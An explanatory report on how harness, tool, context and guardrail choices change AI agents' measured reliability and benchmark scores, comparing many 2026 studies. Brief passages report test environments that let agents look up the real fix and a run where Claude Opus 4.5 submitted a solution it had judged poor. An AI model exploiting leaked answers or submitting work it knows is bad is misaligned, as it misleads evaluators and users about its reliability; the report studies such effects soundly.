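# How changes to an AI agent's harness, tools and guardrails alter its measured reliability

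## What does an agent's reliability record measure?

An AI agent is a language model that runs inside software that lets it act. On its own, the model only produces text. The software around it, called the harness (some writers say "scaffold"), gives the model tools such as a command line or a file editor, runs the tool calls the model requests, feeds the results back and ends the run. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, which write and repair software, work this way. So do customer-service agents that change bookings or issue refunds.

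People who build or buy agents learn from tests and from use how often an agent finishes its work correctly and how often it does damage. This evidence is the agent's operating record. All of it comes from a particular configuration, which is one model in one harness with a fixed set of tools, safety checks, effort setting and approval rules. Developers often change the parts around the model, and they can do so without changing the model itself.

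### One coding task through the loop

Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* traces how an agent handles a request to fix the failing tests in `auth.ts`. The harness first assembles a prompt from standing instructions (the system prompt), a description of each tool and the user's request. According to Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, Codex adds a message that describes the sandbox, the restricted environment in which shell commands run, and explains when the model should ask the user for permission. Another message gives the current working directory. A developer who changes the safety or approval settings therefore also changes the prompt.

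The model responds with a request to run `npm test`, the command that starts the project's tests. The harness runs it and returns the output, which shows three failures. On the next turn, the model requests the code file and its test file. On the third, it edits the code and reruns the tests, and all three pass. It then produces a closing message with no tool call, so the harness ends the loop and reports the cost.

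A guardrail is a check outside the model, such as a fixed rule or a safety classifier, that can block, change or send back a requested action before the harness executes it. In Claude Code, a developer can attach a small program that inspects each tool call before it runs. If the program rejects the call, the model receives the rejection message instead of the tool's output, and typically tries another approach or reports that it could not proceed. An approval gate also comes before execution, but the harness waits for a person's permission. Depending on the permission mode, Claude Code asks about file edits, approves them automatically or hands the decision to a classifier.

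During longer runs, prompts, tool calls and outputs accumulate in the context window, the limited amount of text that the model can process at once. When the window is nearly full, the harness replaces the older messages with a summary. Anthropic warns that this step may lose specific instructions from early in the conversation, so if a user forbids something only in the opening message, the model may no longer have that instruction later in the run.

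The developer can also cap the number of turns in a run or the money spent on it. A cap of two tool-use turns would have stopped the `auth.ts` run just before the edit. The task would have counted as a failure even if the model had acted as it did in those first two turns.

### What can change while the model stays the same

*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) divides the harness into seven layers and calls for every published score to come with a "Harness Card" that discloses them. The right-hand column of the table applies this scheme to the `auth.ts` task.

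| Layer | What it covers | A change that leaves the model alone |
|---|---|---|
| Execution | Sandbox, step and task budgets | Cap the run at two turns |
| Tools | List of tools, their descriptions, error messages | Remove the file editor and leave only the shell |
| Context | Window size, compression, memory | Summarise earlier in the run |
| Scheduling | The loop itself, retries, escalation | Retry a failed command twice |
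| Observability | Logs and traces | Keep only the closing message |
| Verification | Output validation, self-checks | Require a passing test run before the agent may finish |
| Governance | Permissions, limits on side effects, human approval | Approve edits automatically |

Reasoning effort, which controls how much the model reasons before it answers or acts, belongs with these layers. Claude Code offers five levels and uses the model's default unless the developer chooses one. Unlike a change in the other rows, a change in observability doesn't necessarily change what the agent does, but less detailed logs can still hide a harmful step in the middle of a run from whoever counts harmful steps.

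Zhang and colleagues conclude that a benchmark score reflects the model and the harness jointly. They write *s*ₜ for the full state of the task at step *t*, and *c* for the function the harness uses to turn that state into a prompt. The model receives only the part of *s*ₜ that *c* exposes, and draws its next action from a probability distribution π(· | *c*(*s*ₜ)). Changing *c* therefore changes that distribution, even for the same model in the same state, and each action shapes the state that follows. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* also treats an agent test as an evaluation of the model and the harness together. Measured differences in score between harnesses can exceed those between competing models.

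Users do not always choose these changes or notice them. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows a session of the coding agent Qwen Code in which the harness had updated itself without the user's intervention. An update can also change who or what approves the agent's actions. According to Anthropic's glossary for Claude Code, version 2.1.283 made classifier review the built-in default for interactive terminal and VS Code sessions. Earlier versions defaulted to it only on certain subscription plans.

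### Pass rate, pass^k, harm rate and cost

The most common measure is the pass rate, the share of tasks that an agent completes correctly with one attempt per task. A grader should check the result rather than the agent's account of it. In Anthropic's example, a flight-booking agent may say that it has booked the flight, but what counts is whether a reservation exists in the database.

Because a model's output varies from run to run, testers often attempt each task several times. They can then report pass^k, a stricter measure that gives the probability that all *k* attempts at a task succeed. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) gives the formula pass^k = *p*^*k* for independent attempts with success probability *p*. An agent that succeeds on 90% of attempts would succeed eight times in a row about 43% of the time (0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43). Pass@k is the probability of at least one success in *k* attempts, so it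 rises with *k* while pass^k falls. It suits a developer who can try several solutions and keep the one that works, but not a customer who asks once for a refund.

The independence condition can fail. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) notes that correlation between runs often makes the true figure differ from *p*^*k*, as would happen if several attempts met the same faulty server. Differences between tasks also matter. Two agents could each have a pass rate of 90% over the same hundred tasks, with Agent A always solving the same ninety and never the other ten, and Agent B having a 90% chance on each. Averaged over the tasks, pass^8 is 90% for Agent A and 43% for Agent B. A developer can find Agent A's ten bad tasks and avoid giving it those, but Agent B has no such set of tasks to avoid. The right figure also depends on whether the agent will repeat the same tasks. If eight different tasks are picked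 at random and each is run once, either agent will succeed on all eight a little over 40% of the time.

Real agents fall between these two extremes, at widely different points. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) reports twenty attempts at each of 507 business tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ranked fifth by pass rate, at 58.31%, but second by pass^20, at 46.89%. If it had had the same 58.31% chance of success on every task, it would have succeeded twenty times in a row only about 0.002% of the time, so it must have been almost certain to succeed on a large share of the tasks. Kimi-K3 succeeded at least once on 93.89% of the tasks but had a pass^20 of only 17.60%. In coding, *SWE Atlas* (2026) reports that scores fall by a factor of two to three when all three attempts must succeed rather than at least one.

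A perfect record on a task is weaker evidence of reliability than it looks. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) points out that when every attempt succeeds, the usual formula gives an estimated standard error of zero, even though the true success probability may be below one. For example, an agent with a true success rate of 90% will pass all of twenty independent attempts about 12% of the time.

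The harm rate is the share of runs in which the agent carries out an action that violates a stated safety rule. It must be counted separately from success because a run can both pass and violate a rule, as when an airline agent changes a booking correctly but skips the identity check. Harm is also rare enough for a small test to miss. If the true harm rate is 1%, a hundred independent runs will contain no violations 37% of the time.

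Cost per solved task is total spending, including failed attempts, divided by the number of tasks solved. If an agent costs $0.40 a run and solves 80% of its tasks, each solved task costs $0.50. If a new harness raises the pass rate to 84% and the cost of a run to $0.63, each solved task costs $0.75, which is 50% more for a gain of four percentage points. Claude Code may report a cost of zero for a session that crashed, and counting that session as free makes the total too low.

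### Four dimensions of reliability

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, first circulated in February 2026) is the fullest attempt to organise such measures. It reviews practice in aviation, nuclear power, the car industry and other fields where failures can kill people, and derives four dimensions of reliability with twelve metrics in total.

Consistency is how alike an agent's repeated runs are. The score for outcomes is the average of (2*p* − 1)² over the tasks, where *p* is each task's observed success rate. A task that always passes or always fails scores 1, and one that passes half the time scores 0, so Agent A above would score 1 and Agent B 0.64. Other metrics compare the types of action, their order and the resources used across runs.

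Robustness is the pass rate under disturbance divided by the pass rate under normal conditions, capped at 1. The disturbances were tool failures, harmless format changes such as renamed parameters, and paraphrased instructions. Predictability measures whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success rate (for example, 80% success on tasks where it states 80% confidence) and whether it is more confident on the tasks it gets right.

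Rabanser and colleagues measure safety by recording how often an agent breaks a rule and how severe the violations are, weighting low, medium and high severity at 0.25, 0.5 and 1. Their safety score is 1 minus the product of violation frequency and average severity. An agent that commits a high-severity violation in 2% of tasks scores 0.98, and so does one that commits a low-severity violation in 8%, so it helps to read frequency and severity separately. They leave safety out of the overall reliability score because an average could hide an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1%.

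They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, with five runs per task. They used two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 general-assistant tasks that involve web browsing and file handling. τ-bench simulates customer service, and they used only the 26 airline tasks that earlier checking had found free of errors. Over 24 months of releases, overall reliability improved a little on τ-bench and barely on GAIA, while accuracy rose much more. Recent models broke fewer rules and stated their confidence more accurately. Outcome consistency stayed low in all models, and smaller models often matched or beat larger ones on it. Most models coped well with tool failures and format changes, but many did worse when the request was reworded.

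Rabanser and colleagues accept that an agent that always succeeds is automatically consistent, but they argue that current agents are too far from perfect accuracy to make measuring consistency unnecessary. They also used a single harness for each benchmark and acknowledge that other harnesses could give qualitatively different profiles. This limitation is more relevant here, since their results describe 15 models, each in one particular setting.

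### How people use the record

Engineers in older fields define reliability as the probability that a system performs its function without failure, for a stated period and under stated operating conditions. Rabanser and colleagues explain that nobody can yet apply that definition strictly to agents, because failure has no agreed meaning, the distribution of tasks isn't fixed, and operating conditions change as the surrounding software and data change. For now, people base real decisions on the operating record instead.

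The main decision is how much an agent may do unsupervised. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that an organisation could require minimum consistency and safety scores before it moves an agent from a sandboxed pilot into production, and that these minimums should rise with the agent's autonomy. A bad suggestion wastes a little time if a programmer reviews each one, but if the agent's output is the final action, the failure directly affects the customer or the database. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may therefore be useful as an assistant but unacceptable as an autonomous system.

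Suppose a team has watched a coding agent handle 200 tasks like the `auth.ts` repair, with 190 successes and no harmful action, and so lets it work overnight without asking. The next week the vendor keeps the same model but ships a harness that summarises context sooner and describes two tools differently. The team could rely on the 200 runs as much as before, discard them and start again, or give them partial weight. To choose, it needs to know how much the old record still shows about the agent after one part of the configuration changes.

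## How differently does the same model score in different harnesses?

The vendor in that example changed two parts of one harness. Most published comparisons replace the whole harness and score the same model on the same tasks. The reported differences in score range from too small to detect to nearly 48 points.

### The reported gaps

Much of the evidence comes from the coding benchmark SWE-bench and its variants. Each task contains a real issue from a public GitHub repository, and an agent succeeds if its patch (its code edits) makes the repository's tests pass. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks independently of model developers, calls the choice of harness the biggest single influence on SWE-bench Verified performance. It reports the largest score gap between harnesses for each of two models but doesn't name the harnesses.

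Zhang and colleagues quote two scores for Claude Opus 4.5 on SWE-bench Pro, a variant of SWE-bench with longer tasks. One comes from SEAL, Scale AI's standard harness for the benchmark, and the other from Claude Code. They took both scores from a leaderboard kept by Morph rather than running their own experiment. In SEAL, the six leading models were 4.9 points apart, about half of what Opus 4.5 gained from the change of harness.

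In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026) ran 21,730 attempts with nine models on nine benchmarks, using two harnesses on some of the benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified Mini, a 50-task subset, they compared SWE-Agent, a harness for code repair, with a generalist harness that uses the same set-up on every benchmark. SWE-Agent scored higher in 11 of 12 comparisons. On CORE-Bench Hard, where agents reproduce the results of research papers, a specialised harness scored higher than the generalist in 9 of 12. The generalist was cheaper in 20 of the 24 comparisons.

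*Claw-SWE-Bench* (Zheng, Han and colleagues, 2026) controls more of the conditions. Every harness gets the same task prompt, software environment and one-hour limit per task, and the same procedure collects and grades the patches. Each harness keeps its own system prompt, tools, memory and stopping rule. The first version, from June 2026, compared five harnesses, and a September revision compares seven.

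*Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) covers more than coding. In one task, the agent receives a sales table and a policy document, and must produce regional totals that exclude returned items, plus a Word memo with the same figures. The score is how fully the agent completed the task multiplied by a language model's rating of how it worked, or zero if the agent violated a security rule. In the first version, every harness had a perfect security average, so the security rule did not affect the differences between them. The harnesses with the highest and lowest scores were 23.8 points apart on the full score and 21.6 points apart on completion alone.

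In the table, a dash marks a number that the comparison does not report alongside the gap.

| Comparison | Model | Tasks | Harnesses | Runs per task | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, SWE-bench Verified | GPT-5 | 500 | – | – | Up to 11 |
| Epoch AI, SWE-bench Verified | Kimi K2 Thinking | 500 | – | – | Up to 15 |
| Morph, quoted by Zhang and colleagues, SWE-bench Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | – | SEAL, Claude Code | – | 9.5 (45.9% to 55.4%) |
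| Kapoor and colleagues, quoted by Zhang and colleagues, SWE-bench Verified Mini | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 | Generalist, SWE-Agent | – | 34 (34% to 68%) |
| Same | GPT-5, medium effort | 50 | Same | – | 34 (12% to 46%) |
| Same | o4-mini | 50 | Same | – | Nearly 48 |
| Zheng and colleagues, June | GLM 5.1 | 350 | Five | 1 | 12.5 |
| Same | Qwen 3.6-flash | 350 | Five | 1 | 27.4 |
| Zheng and colleagues, September | Qwen 3.6-flash | 350 | Seven | 3 | 24.3 |
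| Yao and colleagues, first version | Average of eight models | 106 | Six | 1 | 23.8 |
| Yao and colleagues, October | Nine models, separately | 300 | Seven | 1 | 5.0 to 9.5 |
| Same | Qwen3.8-27B | 300 | Seven | 1 | 39.2 |

Several of these comparisons rest on one run per task, so some of the smaller gaps may be partly chance.

The largest gaps tend to involve either a weaker model or a harness that suits the task badly. Scores for Qwen 3.6-flash, a small, cheap model, spread more than twice as widely as GLM 5.1's across the same five harnesses. Qwen3.8-27B's scores also spread more widely than those of the other nine models. In their first version, Yao and colleagues also found that models with higher average scores varied less between harnesses. But even Claude Sonnet 4.5, a strong model, lost half its score in the generalist harness. The differences are smaller among harnesses that all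 work well. In the June version of Claw-SWE-Bench, the best three were within 3.1 points of each other with GLM 5.1 and within 7.7 with Qwen 3.6-flash.

No harness is best everywhere. OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent, came first with both models in the June version of Claw-SWE-Bench but last in the first version of Harness-Bench. Nanobot led the configurable harnesses in that version of Harness-Bench but finished near the bottom on Claw-SWE-Bench's coding tasks. It then came last in the October revision of Harness-Bench, which used different tasks, models and competing harnesses. A developer therefore can't assume that a harness that improved one kind of work will improve another.

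Harness-Bench found the largest differences between harnesses in data analysis, tool use and software engineering, and the smallest in office communication, where the work is mainly writing. Among failed runs, 36.4% broke a required output format, for example with malformed data or missing rows. In another 24.6%, the agent did not recover from a tool error or a blocked command. Yao and colleagues compared whole harnesses, so their results can't show which component caused a given failure.

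### The adapter problem

A benchmark can also understate an agent's ability when the harness does not produce output in the form the grader accepts. The SWE-bench grader accepts only a patch, but OpenClaw normally ends its work with a message to a user. Testing OpenClaw on SWE-bench therefore requires an adapter, which is software that converts the agent's work into a patch.

Zheng and colleagues tested two adapters with OpenClaw and GLM 5.1 on all 350 tasks. With the minimal adapter, the model was asked to write the patch as text in its final message. With the full adapter, the agent edited the files directly, and the adapter then computed the patch by comparing the edited files with the originals. The agent succeeded on 67 tasks (19.1%) with the minimal adapter and 257 (73.4%) with the full one. In the September revision, the two figures are 19.3% and 71.2%.

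Most of this difference comes from patches that the grader could not apply. A patch written as text needs exact line numbers and surrounding lines of code, and a small error can make the whole patch unusable. With the minimal adapter, 69.1% of submissions could not be applied, compared with fewer than 1.5% with the full one. The grader could apply about 108 of the minimal adapter's patches, and 67 of those (62%) solved the task. The full adapter also prepared the workspace differently and used a different prompt, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the patch format.

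Whether 19.1% is a fair measure of reliability depends on how people will use the agent. A programmer who lets OpenClaw edit files directly would never see the formatting failures, but a company whose software requires a text patch in the final message would see them constantly. Changing the adapter would more than triple that company's success rate with the same model and agent loop.

Mismatches also occur outside coding. Kapoor and colleagues found one in AssistantBench, a test of web research. Under the benchmark's instructions, agents return a blank answer when they can't find the information, but the harness's instructions were to return an answer and set a separate field to "false". Some models then returned an explanation of why they had not answered, and the grader marked it wrong.

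Other faults raise scores. A harness in the official repository of τ-bench contained examples taken from the benchmark. Kapoor and colleagues discovered this only after running the harness, and dropped its results. Zheng and colleagues found that some test environments gave agents access to later versions of the code, where they could look up the real fix. When they removed those versions, Claude Opus 4.7's score fell from 84.7% to 76.7% on the 300 affected tasks, while GPT-5.5's changed by about a point or less, so the original comparison had favored Claude.

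### A comparison with no clear difference

In February 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found no clear benefit from using the vendors' own harnesses. It had already measured the time horizons of Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 in its own harnesses, and it repeated the tests with Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex. An agent's time horizon is the length of task it completes in 50% of attempts, measured by how long a skilled person would need.

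METR used ReAct as its own harness for Claude Opus 4.5 and Triframe for GPT-5. ReAct is a plain loop in which the model acts, receives the result and acts again. Before each action in Triframe, one copy of the model gives advice, several propose actions and several more rate the proposals. Triframe then executes the highest-rated action. In preliminary measurements, each model had done better in its assigned harness than in the other, so METR compared the vendors' products with the stronger of its two harnesses for each model.

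METR then bootstrapped its results, drawing many random resamples and counting how often each harness did better. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the resamples. Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%, which favors Triframe but is not statistically significant.

The tester read transcripts of tasks on which the products had done much worse, looking for technical causes. The grader had rejected some correct answers because they contained extra spaces or line breaks, so the tester rescored those runs. Raising Claude Code's budget from 8 million to 32 million tokens (the chunks of text that a model processes), in case the original budget had been too small, barely changed the preliminary result.

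One likely explanation is that people mostly use Claude Code and Codex for work they check in on, while METR's tasks run unattended. GPT-5 in Codex often ended a run by offering further help, although there was no user to reply. In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code wrote a four-step plan, identified its solution as poor at the last step, and submitted it anyway.

Claude Opus 4.5 did gain from Claude Code on SWE-bench Pro, where it scored 9.5 points higher than with SEAL. *SpatialBench* (2025), a benchmark for analysing biological data tied to positions in a tissue, also reports large differences for this model between a slightly modified minimal coding harness, Claude Code and the Latch agent. Claude Code and Latch helped mainly on tasks with many steps and intermediate programming. On clustering, which groups similar measurements, the reported contrast was 65.9% against 33.3%.

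These findings are compatible because each gap also depends on the tasks and the baseline harness. METR's result does not prove that the harnesses perform equally, because METR tested two models, described its versions of the two products as rough, and a modest difference might not have reached statistical significance. The result still counts against the assumption that a vendor's specialised harness will always bring out more of a model's ability.

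### How mixed harnesses reverse a ranking

A leaderboard can rank two models in the wrong order even when one is better in every harness. The table below shows this with the June results from Zheng and colleagues.

| Harness | GLM 5.1, pass rate | GLM 5.1, cost per solved task | Qwen 3.6-flash, pass rate | Qwen 3.6-flash, cost per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | 73.4% | $1.08 | 66.0% | $0.31 |
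| Hermes | 71.1% | $1.33 | 62.6% | $0.47 |
| ZeroClaw | 70.3% | $1.56 | 58.3% | $0.24 |
| GenericAgent | 63.1% | $0.39 | 38.6% | $0.11 |
| Nanobot | 60.9% | $3.61 | 47.4% | $0.80 |

GLM 5.1 beats Qwen by 7.4 to 24.5 points in every row. But if one team submitted GLM 5.1 in Nanobot and another submitted Qwen in OpenClaw, a leaderboard that lists only the models would put Qwen first, by 66.0% to 60.9%. That ranking would be correct for the two agents as submitted but misleading about the models. A buyer choosing between the two agents would be better off with the Qwen one, which also costs less than a tenth as much per solved task.

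Even when two models use the same harness, which one scores higher can depend on the harness. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) compares 66 pairings of models and harnesses on three benchmarks of command-line and professional work. On a 63-task part of Terminal-Bench 4, Claude scores higher than GPT in the OpenHands harness. GPT leads in each of the three other configurable harnesses, with its largest margin, 30 points, in PI. Kapoor and colleagues found a similar split in web browsing, where Claude models did better in Browser-Use and OpenAI models did better in SeeAct, a harness that works from screenshots.

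The ranking can also depend on what the tester measures. *When Agents Fail* (2026) finds that task performance and the share of runs that complete validly favour different pairings of model and harness. DeepSeek V4 Flash Preview had nearly the same average rate of valid completion in four harnesses, between 91.30% and 93.98%.

Another frequently quoted reversal is less convincing. Zhang and colleagues report that adding a search tool called WarpGrep to otherwise identical software reversed the ranking of MiniMax 2.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 on SWE-bench Pro. They also report that the tool raised scores by 2.1 to 2.2 points across models. If both models received the tool and gained that much, they could swap places only if their scores had been within about 0.1 points of each other. If only one received it, the reversal shows the effect of mixing harnesses, not that the tool suits one model better.

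### The case for disclosure

Zhang and colleagues argue that scores on long tasks are valid for comparing models only if the publishers of those scores disclose the harness. Without that disclosure, readers can't tell whether a higher score came from the model, the harness or the combination, and other researchers can't reproduce it. Funders may also credit the model with an improvement that came from the harness. Zhang and colleagues propose a "Harness Card" as a remedy.

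Current practice gives this argument some support. Kapoor and colleagues reviewed earlier evaluations on their nine benchmarks and found only two on which anyone had tested four or more of their models in the same harness.

Zhang and colleagues also defend a stronger claim, the Binding Constraint Thesis. It holds that for long tasks and models of comparable ability, the harness often accounts for as much variation in scores as the model, or more. They write *B*(*M*, *H*) for the score of model *M* in harness *H*, and split its variance into three parts:

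Var(*B*) = Var over models of each model's average + Var over harnesses of each harness's average + interaction

The interaction is the remaining variation in scores, which arises because some models suit some harnesses better than others. If it is large, no single ranking of models holds across harnesses.

With the ten pass rates in the table above weighted equally, the formula assigns about 51% of the variance to the harness, 41% to the model and 9% to the interaction. Without GenericAgent and Nanobot, the harness's share drops to about 18% and the model's rises to 79%. Whether the results support the thesis therefore depends heavily on which harnesses and models the tester includes. Zhang and colleagues restrict their thesis to models of comparable ability, which keeps the variation between models small. In OpenClaw alone, the nine models that Zheng and colleagues tested ranged from 48.6%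 to 78.0%, a wider spread than either model in the table showed across the five harnesses.

The case for disclosure holds even if the thesis is false. According to Zhang and colleagues, papers often present gains of 2 to 4 points as meaningful progress in models. The smallest gap in the revised Harness-Bench is larger, at 5.0 points.

When testers disclose their harnesses, readers can see which scores aren't comparable, but they still don't know how the models compare. Zhang and colleagues accept two methods for finding out. A tester can run every model in the same harness, which gives a clean ranking for that harness only. Or the tester can run every model in several harnesses and report how much each factor matters and how often the ranking reverses. They reject averaging over more benchmarks as a solution, because harness effects need not cancel out.

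Epoch AI recommends a standard harness such as mini-SWE-agent for comparing models, and leading products such as Claude Code for finding out what the best agents can do. It warns that tuning a harness separately for each model risks fitting the harness to the benchmark. But a standard harness may suit some models better than others.

Testing many combinations is also expensive. One run of GPT-5.5 in OpenClaw over the 350 tasks cost about $1,400, so running one model three times in each of seven harnesses would cost about $29,000. Zheng and colleagues therefore selected an 80-task version that costs about 23% as much. Its average pass rate was within half a point of the full benchmark's, but they measured this on the same 17 configurations they had used to select the tasks.

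How the harness connects to the model also affects the score, so naming only the harness and the model may leave out something important. According to Epoch AI, MiniMax reported a 23-point difference on τ-bench between its own programming interface and the standard one that many providers share. Kapoor and colleagues found that some providers switch to a different model under the same name without notice. A useful disclosure would therefore also state the interface, the provider and the date of the test.

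## Is the gap larger than the difference between two identical runs?

Several of the gaps above come from one run in each harness. An agent's score varies even between identical runs, so two equally good harnesses would still show some gap. Rerunning the same configuration on the same tasks gives an idea of how large that gap would be.

### How much identical runs differ

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran twelve configurations ten times each on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The configurations combined three models, two harnesses and two settings of temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of each token is. The best and worst runs of the same configuration differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the configuration.

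The variation persisted at temperature zero, where the model should always choose the most probable token. Rounding in the arithmetic depends on the hardware and on how the server groups requests, and a tiny difference can change which token is most probable. In one task from the Django web framework, Qwen3-32B produced the same first 93 tokens in two runs at temperature zero, then the wording of its reasoning diverged slightly. One run searched a single file and inserted code where it broke the syntax, while the other searched the whole directory, read more of the code and solved the task.

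The range over ten runs is wider than the usual difference between two. The median standard deviation was 1.5 points, so the difference between two independent runs has a standard deviation of about √2 × 1.5 ≈ 2.1 points. Chance alone produces a gap of more than 4 points in about one in twenty comparisons. With 350 tasks instead of 500, that threshold rises to about 5 points. The gaps of 12.5 and 27.4 points in the June version of Claw-SWE-Bench are therefore much too large to be due to chance, but the 3.1-point gap between its best three harnesses with GLM 5.1 could be. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that reliably detecting a two-point gain takes about nine runs of each agent.

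An agent's average score can stay nearly the same across identical runs even when the outcomes of individual tasks change. *AgentLens* (2026) reports five runs of one configuration of GLM-5.1, a mid-range model chosen because its results were likely to vary. The overall quality score had a standard deviation of only 0.94 on a 100-point scale, but 16 of the 32 combinations of scenario and user persona passed in some runs and failed in others. Of the rest, 15 passed every time and one failed every time.

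A team that cares about one job can't average over hundreds of tasks. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) had six pairings of agent and model each try 52 times to improve a program that predicts flight delays. They scored each result by AUC, the probability that the program ranks a late flight above an on-time one. The median standard deviation between runs of the same pairing was 0.0107, larger than the 0.0095 gap between the best and worst pairing averages. Comparisons based on three runs put the weaker pairing ahead 28% to 44% of the time.

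### Seven models, three harnesses and a rerun

Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, compared harness swaps with reruns directly. They used three harnesses: Claude Code, OpenCode (an open-source coding agent), and mini-SWE-agent, which gives the model only a shell and never shortens the conversation. They divided SWE-bench Verified into a hard set of 45 tasks, each of which annotators had estimated would take an hour or more, and a large set of 447 others. Seven models ran on the hard set, and four of those also ran on the large set. Liu and Han reran every model at least once, and reran five of them in all three harnesses.

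On the hard set, the median flip rate was 13% both between reruns and between harnesses, and 26% between models. On the large set, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash ran twice in every harness. Reruns flipped 6% to 8% of its outcomes, and harness swaps flipped 7% to 8%.

Flips in opposite directions cancel, so the difference in pass rate is smaller than the flip rate. With Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Code passed 11 tasks that mini-SWE-agent failed, and failed 3 that mini-SWE-agent passed. That is 14 flips in 391 tasks (3.6%), but the pass rates differ by only 2.0 points. Equal flip rates don't prove that two harnesses are equally good, because the flips might mostly favour one of them.

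Liu and Han also looked for tasks that one harness reliably wins. With the two Qwen models on the hard set, they found 12 cases in which two harnesses got different results on the same task in both runs. The same harness won both times in 5 cases and the winner changed in 7, about what chance would produce. The test is small, however. In the corresponding comparison between the two models, the same model won both times in 10 of 15 cases, which could also be chance.

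The table shows pass rates on the large set. Where a cell has two figures, the second is a rerun.

| Harness | Claude Opus 5.5 (391 tasks) | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 95.1% | 82.7%, 84.0% | 78.2% | 69.7% |
| mini-SWE-agent | 93.1% | 82.7%, 80.9% | 79.3% | 71.5%, 70.3% |
| OpenCode | 93.4% | 82.9%, 84.3% | 70.1% | 66.6% |

There were twelve comparisons between harnesses, three for each of the four models. In eight of them, the 90% confidence interval for the difference lay entirely within 5 points of zero. The other four all involved OpenCode with a Qwen model. Averaged over the four models, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by 0.2 points, and the confidence interval for that difference lay within 2 points of zero.

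A single run of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash could have been misleading. In the first run, the three harnesses scored within 0.2 points of each other. In the second, mini-SWE-agent scored 3.4 points below OpenCode, a statistically significant difference even after correction for multiple comparisons. Across both runs, the difference was 1.8 points and not significant.

The hard set is too small to answer such questions for a single model. Two runs typically have different results on about six of its 45 tasks. Even if the same harness passed all six, the difference would be barely significant (p = 2 × 0.5⁶ ≈ 0.03). A test on this set would detect a true difference of 13 points about half the time. A test on the large set would detect a true difference of about 5 points 80% of the time.

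A 5-point bound is tight for comparing scores, but it leaves room for a change in failure rate that would matter to someone relying on an agent. The team in the first section saw 190 successes in 200 tasks. If a new harness lowered that pass rate from 95% to 90%, the agent would fail twice as often. With Claude Opus 5.5, the 2-point difference between Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent meant 19 failures against 27. That difference wasn't significant after correction, but the experiment could not rule out a real difference of that size.

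### Where the harness did matter

The clearest harness effect was with Qwen3.8-27B on the large set, where OpenCode scored 8 points below Claude Code and 9 below mini-SWE-agent. Liu and Han trace at least part of this to the cap on the length of a single model response. When a response hit the cap, Claude Code prompted the model to continue, but OpenCode did not. In OpenCode, 34 attempts ended when a response hit the cap, and 33 of them failed. In Claude Code, the cap cut off responses in 52 attempts, but only one was lost as a result.

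Liu and Han then raised OpenCode's cap from 32,000 to 131,000 tokens on the 73 affected tasks. Successes rose from 86 to 99 out of 146 attempts. The increase fits the explanation but was not quite statistically significant (*p* = 0.076).

With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the hard set, OpenCode did best, passing 27 of the 45 tasks in each run. Mini-SWE-agent passed 21 and 20, which gives OpenCode an average lead of 14 percentage points. This lead is less secure than the deficit because it is the largest of 21 comparisons on a small set. On the large set, the same model's scores in the two harnesses differed by less than 2 points.

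Reasoning settings can also interact with the harness. Switching off reasoning lowered one Qwen model's score in mini-SWE-agent but made no detectable difference in the other two harnesses. A team therefore can't assume that a harness effect reported for another model will appear in its own agent, or even that it will go in the same direction.

### Cost differences

Harnesses sometimes differed much more in cost than in pass rate. With GLM-5.3-Flash on the hard set, an attempt in Claude Code cost 3.2 times as much as one in OpenCode in the first run and 4.0 times as much in the second. The cost per solved task was 4.28 yuan in Claude Code and 1.36 yuan in OpenCode, with no detectable difference in pass rate. With Claude Opus 5.5, the most expensive harness cost only 8% more per attempt than the cheapest.

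These differences come from the instructions and tool descriptions that the harness sends at every step, the history it keeps, and the number of steps the model takes. The fixed instructions take up about 16,600 tokens in Claude Code, 7,000 in OpenCode and 800 in mini-SWE-agent. But with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, mini-SWE-agent used the most tokens of the three, because it took 141 steps per task, compared with 104 for Claude Code, and sent its growing history again at each step.

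*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) reports a far larger difference between harnesses in token use than in pass rate. It tested Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5 in three open-source harnesses (Goose, OpenCode and OpenHands-SDK) on 50 command-line tasks, with one run per task for each combination of model and harness. With the same model, pass rates differed between harnesses by 0 to 8 percentage points. Only the 8-point gap came close to statistical significance, with an interval from 0 to 18 points. OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose with both models.

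Part of that factor of 40 may come from how each harness counts tokens. Goose's total with Qwen works out to roughly 750 tokens per turn, which is less than the fixed instructions alone in mini-SWE-agent, so Goose's counter probably leaves something out. Vats and Golev list differences in token accounting among the likely causes. Their failure table also gives 17 solved tasks for Goose with MiniMax, but the reported pass rate of 38% implies 19.

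They also conclude that, other things being equal, 40 times the tokens means about 40 times the spending. That doesn't follow if the extra tokens are mostly repeated history, which providers bill at a discount. The maker of DeepSeek-V4-Flash charges about 3% of the normal input price for such tokens, and the maker of GLM-5.3-Flash charges about 29%.

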